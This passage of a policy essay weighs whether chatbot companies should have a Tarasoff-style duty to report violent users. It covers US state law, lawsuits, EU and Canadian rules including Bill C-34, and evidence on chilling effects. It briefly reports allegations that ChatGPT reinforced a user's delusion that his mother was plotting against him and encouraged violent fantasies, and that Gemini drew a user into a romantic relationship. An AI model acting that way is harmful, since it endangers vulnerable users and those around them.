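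Other states differ. Lior counts 29 with a mandatory duty, 17 that only permit therapists to break a confidence, and four with no rule. An earlier survey by the economist Griffin Edwards put the figures at 33, 11 and six. *The Tarasoff Rule* also lists six states without a statute or case law on the question, including Kansas and Nevada. Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found statutes in 37 states. Some applied only to imminent danger and others to any serious danger, and some required an identifiable victim.

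Therapists seldom lose these cases. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* found 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006, only six with a verdict for the plaintiff. Appeal courts sent another 17 back to lower courts, including seven from states whose statutes permitted a warning but did not require one. The paper therefore suggests that a law permitting warnings may expose clinicians to more liability than a law clearly requiring them, presumably because clinicians who followed a clear rule can point to it in court. The numbers are too small to prove this, but they suggest that letting companies decide whether to report users may not protect them from lawsuits.

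### Lior's case for a duty on AI companies

Lior, a law professor, argues that courts could extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies. Like therapists, these companies sometimes know that a particular person may be dangerous when nobody else does. Lior thinks a duty is easier to justify for companies than for therapists, because a therapist must break a promise of confidentiality to give a warning, and chatbot companies have made their users much weaker promises. A court could also judge a company's staff by the ordinary standard of negligence, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

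Weak confidentiality protection for chatbot users can also be an argument against requiring companies to report them. A patient may sue a psychiatrist who gives a warning too readily, and one court held a psychiatrist liable for breach of confidentiality after such a warning. A chatbot company that reports a harmless user faces much less legal risk. If it could lose millions for failing to report but almost nothing for reporting wrongly, its lawyers would advise it to report every doubtful case. A legislature that created the duty would therefore need to give users some remedy for careless reports.

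Lior acknowledges several difficulties. Predicting violence is hard even for psychiatrists, as the Baxstrom patients showed, and a company's reviewers usually have less training and have never met the user. A therapist with 50 patients can think about each one, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to rely on software to find the dangerous ones. Most of the flags would be wrong, so a duty covering everything in the company's records would encourage more surveillance and many mistaken reports.

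A reporting rule also has to settle whom the company must protect. Poddar had named Tarasoff, so a phone call might have saved her, but many users who talk about violence name nobody. Some courts have required only that the harm be foreseeable, while others have required a closer connection between the threat and a particular victim. The second approach makes sense if the purpose is to warn the victim, because nobody can warn people who can't yet be identified, but it makes less sense if the purpose is to let the police investigate the person making threats.

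A broad duty could also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they don't learn anything they would have to report. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that the danger is well known. Lior proposes a more limited duty that would begin once automated systems have flagged a conversation, and considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because staff had also reviewed the chats.

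Mosk's opinion supports an even narrower version, in which a company would be liable only if its staff had actually concluded that a user was dangerous. Judges would not have to decide what a competent reviewer should have predicted, but reviewers would have a reason to avoid writing "credible" in their notes. To discourage that, a court would also have to look at what the company did. If it had banned a user for planning violence, it would struggle to claim that it saw no danger.

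### Lawsuits over missing warnings

In lawsuits against AI companies, "failure to warn" can mean either failing to tell customers that a product is dangerous, as in product liability, or failing to tell other people that a customer is dangerous, as under *Tarasoff*.

In March 2026, Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google. Gavalas had killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot Gemini. The father's failure-to-warn claim is of the first kind, but he also alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior thinks such facts could support a duty to protect. Thirty-eight flags seem hard to ignore, although a court would need to know how many other users are flagged that often without coming to harm. Google could have responded by pausing the account or contacting someone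 the user had chosen in advance, neither of which requires calling the police.

In 2025, a Connecticut man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate has sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. If that is true, the main wrong is what the chatbot told him, which would be wrong even if companies had no duty to report anyone.

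The Tumbler Ridge survivors' lawsuits are closer to *Tarasoff*, because they allege that OpenAI's investigators recognised the danger and recommended telling the police. If the survivors can prove this, even Mosk's narrow test would favour them. They still have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar, and that a report would probably have prevented the attack. The second will be difficult to show because the police already knew her. Tarasoff's parents had a simpler argument on this point, since their daughter could have stayed away from Poddar if somebody had warned her.

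### What American and European law require now

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies from handing over the contents of their customers' messages. But if a company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay, it may give the messages to a government body, though it doesn't have to.

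Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress was thinking of email and data storage. If it does, the emergency exception lets OpenAI send Owen's messages to the police but not to Ruth, whereas California expects a therapist to warn both the police and the person threatened. OpenAI could send the messages to Ruth only under another exception, for instance if Owen's acceptance of the terms of service counted as consent.

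State legislators have so far concentrated on suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws on "companion chatbots". These laws require operators to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to direct users who show signs of either to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Attorneys general usually enforce the laws, but users can also sue in several states, including California and Washington. None of the laws specifies how alarming a conversation must be before the company has to end it.

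A Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, would treat users who threaten others much as the existing laws treat users who threaten to harm themselves. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the chatbot would have to respond to a "credible crisis expression" by encouraging the user to seek human support and giving the number of the crisis line.

The European Union comes closer to a duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only "likely to take place". The article requires only a suspicion and does not mention imminence, so it could cover users whose cases fall short of OpenAI's published threshold.

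It is less clear whether Article 18 applies to chatbots. ChatGPT stores its users' past conversations, but people use it to get answers, not to store files. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a company has to report what it learns but doesn't have to search for it.

An American law that required companies to search their users' files would face a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. The federal law on child abuse images reflects this distinction, since it requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to search. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the duty to report did not by itself make the internet company AOL a government agent when it scanned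 users' files.

The Fourth Amendment would probably apply if the law required companies to scan their users' chats. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules, including some tests that the rules encouraged but did not require. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, so a scanning law might survive too. But the railway tests were meant to prevent accidents, while scans that send people's names to the police look much more like criminal investigation, for which officers usually need a warrant. If judges found the scans unlawful, prosecutors might not be able to use the chats in court, which could make it harder to convict people like Zhou, whom the law was meant to catch.

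### Canada's Bill C-34

Tumbler Ridge put more pressure on Canada's government than on any other. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, which is mainly about protecting children but also covers chatbots. The Government of Canada (2026) said the Act would make online services responsible for "addressing harm before it occurs". The bill places its duties on companies and creates no power to detain a user, although that phrase sounds like pre-crime.

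The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) addresses users' violent intentions in two main places. Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where they can talk to a person. The section does not require the threat to be credible or imminent. Read literally, it could apply to a man who tells ChatGPT that he will drive home after six beers, since that could kill someone. This breadth is easier to defend because the consequence for the user is mild.

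Section 58 requires each company to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and to publish a version of it. The plan must describe the "criteria and processes, if any" by which the company decides whether to tell the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. If the company has made such reports, it must also tell the Commission how many, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The published version must leave out the circumstances, along with anything else about the reports that could harm an investigation.

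The words "if any" mean that a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria and never calls the police. Section 58 doesn't require it to report anyone. British Columbia had asked for a duty to report, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but criticised the lack of one. In Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), Sharma added that the federal minister, Marc Miller, wants guidelines to set out when companies should report. Guidelines would leave companies more room to disagree than a statute would.

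Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, thinks the government was right to leave out the duty. In March 2026, he argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chat is more like a private message than a social media post, because only the user and the company can normally see it. If the law protects emails and searches from constant monitoring, it should protect chats too. A defender of mandatory reports could answer that an email company only carries messages between other people, while a chatbot company's own product replies to the user and might help him plan an attack. This is a good reason for companies to watch what their chatbots say, but a weaker reason to report a user whom the chatbot has refused to help.

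The bill largely follows Geist's earlier recommendation to make companies disclose their safety rules. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist calls section 51 the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge and considers the duties on chatbots reasonable, but complains mainly that nobody can tell which services they cover. The bill defines a chatbot by whether it is "capable" of simulating a sustained human relationship. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all are, but later regulations could exempt some systems. The bill requires a review after five years, which must consider whether companies should have to notify the police.

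The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects to much more of the bill. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argues in an Epoch Times article that companies can comply with section 51 only by monitoring every conversation, and that this will discourage people from discussing subjects like terrorism or mental health. He also fears that companies facing fines of up to 3 per cent of their global revenue will send doubtful cases to the police, who would then see private messages without a judge's permission.

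His point about monitoring seems right. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt someone who announces a killing unless software has recognised the announcement. But the software need not store the message or show it to anyone. ChatGPT already processes every message to answer it, so section 51 by itself could add very little surveillance.

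Neilson also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 might include the police. Even if they did, the section requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service, but doesn't require the company to give the service the user's name. Neilson's worry about excessive reporting is more plausible, but the pressure to over-report is more likely to come from lawsuits and bad publicity than from the fines. A company can satisfy section 58 by describing its criteria honestly, however strict they are.

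The bill is still before a committee of the House of Commons. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority and can reject any amendment.

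Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, Canadians may wait a long time to read a safety plan. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who said that, by the government's estimate, the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. Companies may not have to disclose their criteria before 2028.

### Do people stop talking?

Clark's objection to *Tarasoff* was a prediction about behaviour, and Edwards tested it in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted different rules at different times, so he could compare changes in their homicide rates. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Perhaps dangerous patients said less or stayed away from therapy, or therapists avoided treating them.

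The estimate already accounts for any lives that warnings saved. In a state with 400 homicides a year, it would mean 20 more deaths. But the size of the effect is a reason for caution. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit one homicide in ten, their killings would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5 per cent. Edwards had only state-level data, so he could not check whether the extra killers had avoided treatment. States also did not adopt these laws at random, and other changes, such as the spread of crack cocaine in the 1980s, affected them differently. The disagreement over how many states have a mandatory duty adds to the uncertainty, because reclassifying a few states could change the result.

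Even if Edwards is right about therapists, requiring chatbot companies to report users could have a different effect. Therapy is supposed to make violent patients less violent, so the public is worse off when they leave. The same is true when an angry man stops confiding in ChatGPT, if it was calming him down. But if it was encouraging his fantasies, as it allegedly did at Tumbler Ridge, everyone may be better off when he stops.

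Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance. It tracked monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the revelations, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

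Reading about the Taliban is legal and often useful, so this is some evidence that surveillance discourages harmless people. But Penney counted page views and could not ask people why they had stopped reading. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles just before the revelations, which may explain part of the later fall. Penney also studied reactions to a secret government programme. People might react less strongly to a company that publishes its rules, or more strongly, because they tell a chatbot much more than they tell an encyclopedia.

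Research on chatbots is at an earlier stage. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 users of ChatGPT and similar systems. Some left out or falsified sensitive details, and some asked only for general advice. Others shared private information anyway because the answers were more useful. The interviews show that some people censor themselves, but a sample of 19 is too small to estimate how many do. The participants were worried about what might happen to their data in general, and the study took place before OpenAI disclosed its referrals to the police.

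Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disclosed more to an interviewer they believed was fully automated. This suggests that publicity about human reviewers will make users more guarded. Only the companies could measure this properly. OpenAI could compare how often people in Florida and in other states discussed depression or anger before and after the news of Zhou's arrest in May 2026. A fall in Florida alone would suggest that people there had become more careful, though it would not show whether any of them had been dangerous.

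### Five remedies compared

Legislators have options besides imposing a duty to report and doing nothing. The table compares how five remedies would have affected Van Rootselaar in June 2025, and how they would affect a novelist whose murder scene the software wrongly flags as a plan.

| Remedy | Van Rootselaar, June 2025 | The novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory report on suspicion | The police learn of the chats | The police may learn of the scene, unless a reviewer recognises it as fiction |
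| Discretion under a published policy | The company decides, but must follow its own rules | A reviewer probably dismisses the flag |
| Referral to a support service | The chatbot suggests a crisis line | The chatbot suggests a crisis line |
| Independent audit | No immediate effect, but an auditor could later question the decision | No immediate effect, but an auditor could find the mistake |
| Notice and appeal | Van Rootselaar could challenge the ban, or a report if the company made one | The novelist learns of any report and can correct it |

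Mandatory reporting would take the decision away from executives who may be thinking about the company's reputation, as the Tumbler Ridge survivors allege OpenAI's were. It would also treat users of different chatbots more equally. But a duty based on suspicion would lead companies to report many more harmless people to the police, and *Tarasoff* shows how little a report may achieve if officers talk to the person briefly and leave. A government that wanted more reports would also need to pay for people to follow them up.

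*Between 988 and 911* (the US crisis line and emergency number), from the New York University Center on Tech Policy, mainly proposes **discretion under a published policy**. Companies would have to adopt, publish and follow a policy on violent users. They would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after human review, and use their own judgement about worrying conversations that were not clearly illegal. The proposal includes privacy protections but no general duty to monitor. Companies would be judged by whether they carried out their policies in good faith.

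This would require more of companies than Bill C-34, which lets them have no policy at all. It might not have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar, though, because it requires a referral only when the threat is imminent. The company would still have had discretion, as it did in reality, but the survivors could have compared its decision with a published rule. Publishing the rule would show a careful planner which details to leave out, but OpenAI has already published its general threshold, and its users would gain more from knowing how the company applies it.

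**Referral to a support service** is the remedy in section 51 and the existing state laws. The New York University proposal would also use the 988 crisis line in some cases where violent talk is part of a personal crisis. Referral suits people who are frightened by their own thoughts, like the man who keeps imagining hitting his wife, but it does nothing for the person in danger if the user ignores the number. If Poddar had typed his plan into a chatbot and it had only referred him to a helpline, Tarasoff would not have been warned, just as she was not in 1969.

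**Independent audits** would show outsiders whether a company follows the rules it publishes. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends giving independent researchers and oversight bodies a way to examine how chatbots behave, and the same access could cover referrals. Auditors would need to read a sample of the flags that reviewers dismissed as well as the cases they reported, or they would miss dangerous people whom reviewers had wrongly dismissed. Since this would expose more private chats to another reader, auditors should see them without names wherever possible.

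**Notice and appeal** would help reported users, whom the other remedies mostly ignore. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but an appeal against a report is of little use once the police have visited. Telling users beforehand could be dangerous, because they might destroy evidence or attack sooner. Delayed notice avoids most of this risk. Under US law, a judge who has authorised a wiretap must normally ensure that its target is notified within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone the notice for good reason. A company could follow a similar timetable and send the user a copy of what it told the police.

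Canada's privacy law already requires a company that discloses someone's personal information because of an emergency to tell that person in writing without delay. But a separate provision lets a company report an expected crime to the authorities without telling the person. Section 36 of Bill C-34 would forbid a social media service to mention a report to the police when it tells a user what it has done about a flagged post. The bill has no such rule for chatbots, so Parliament could still give their users a right to notice before the bill passes.

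If the company agrees on appeal that it misread the novelist's scene, it should apologize, restore her account, and tell the police in writing that the report was wrong. Otherwise, officers who stop her for something else five years later might find only the original accusation.
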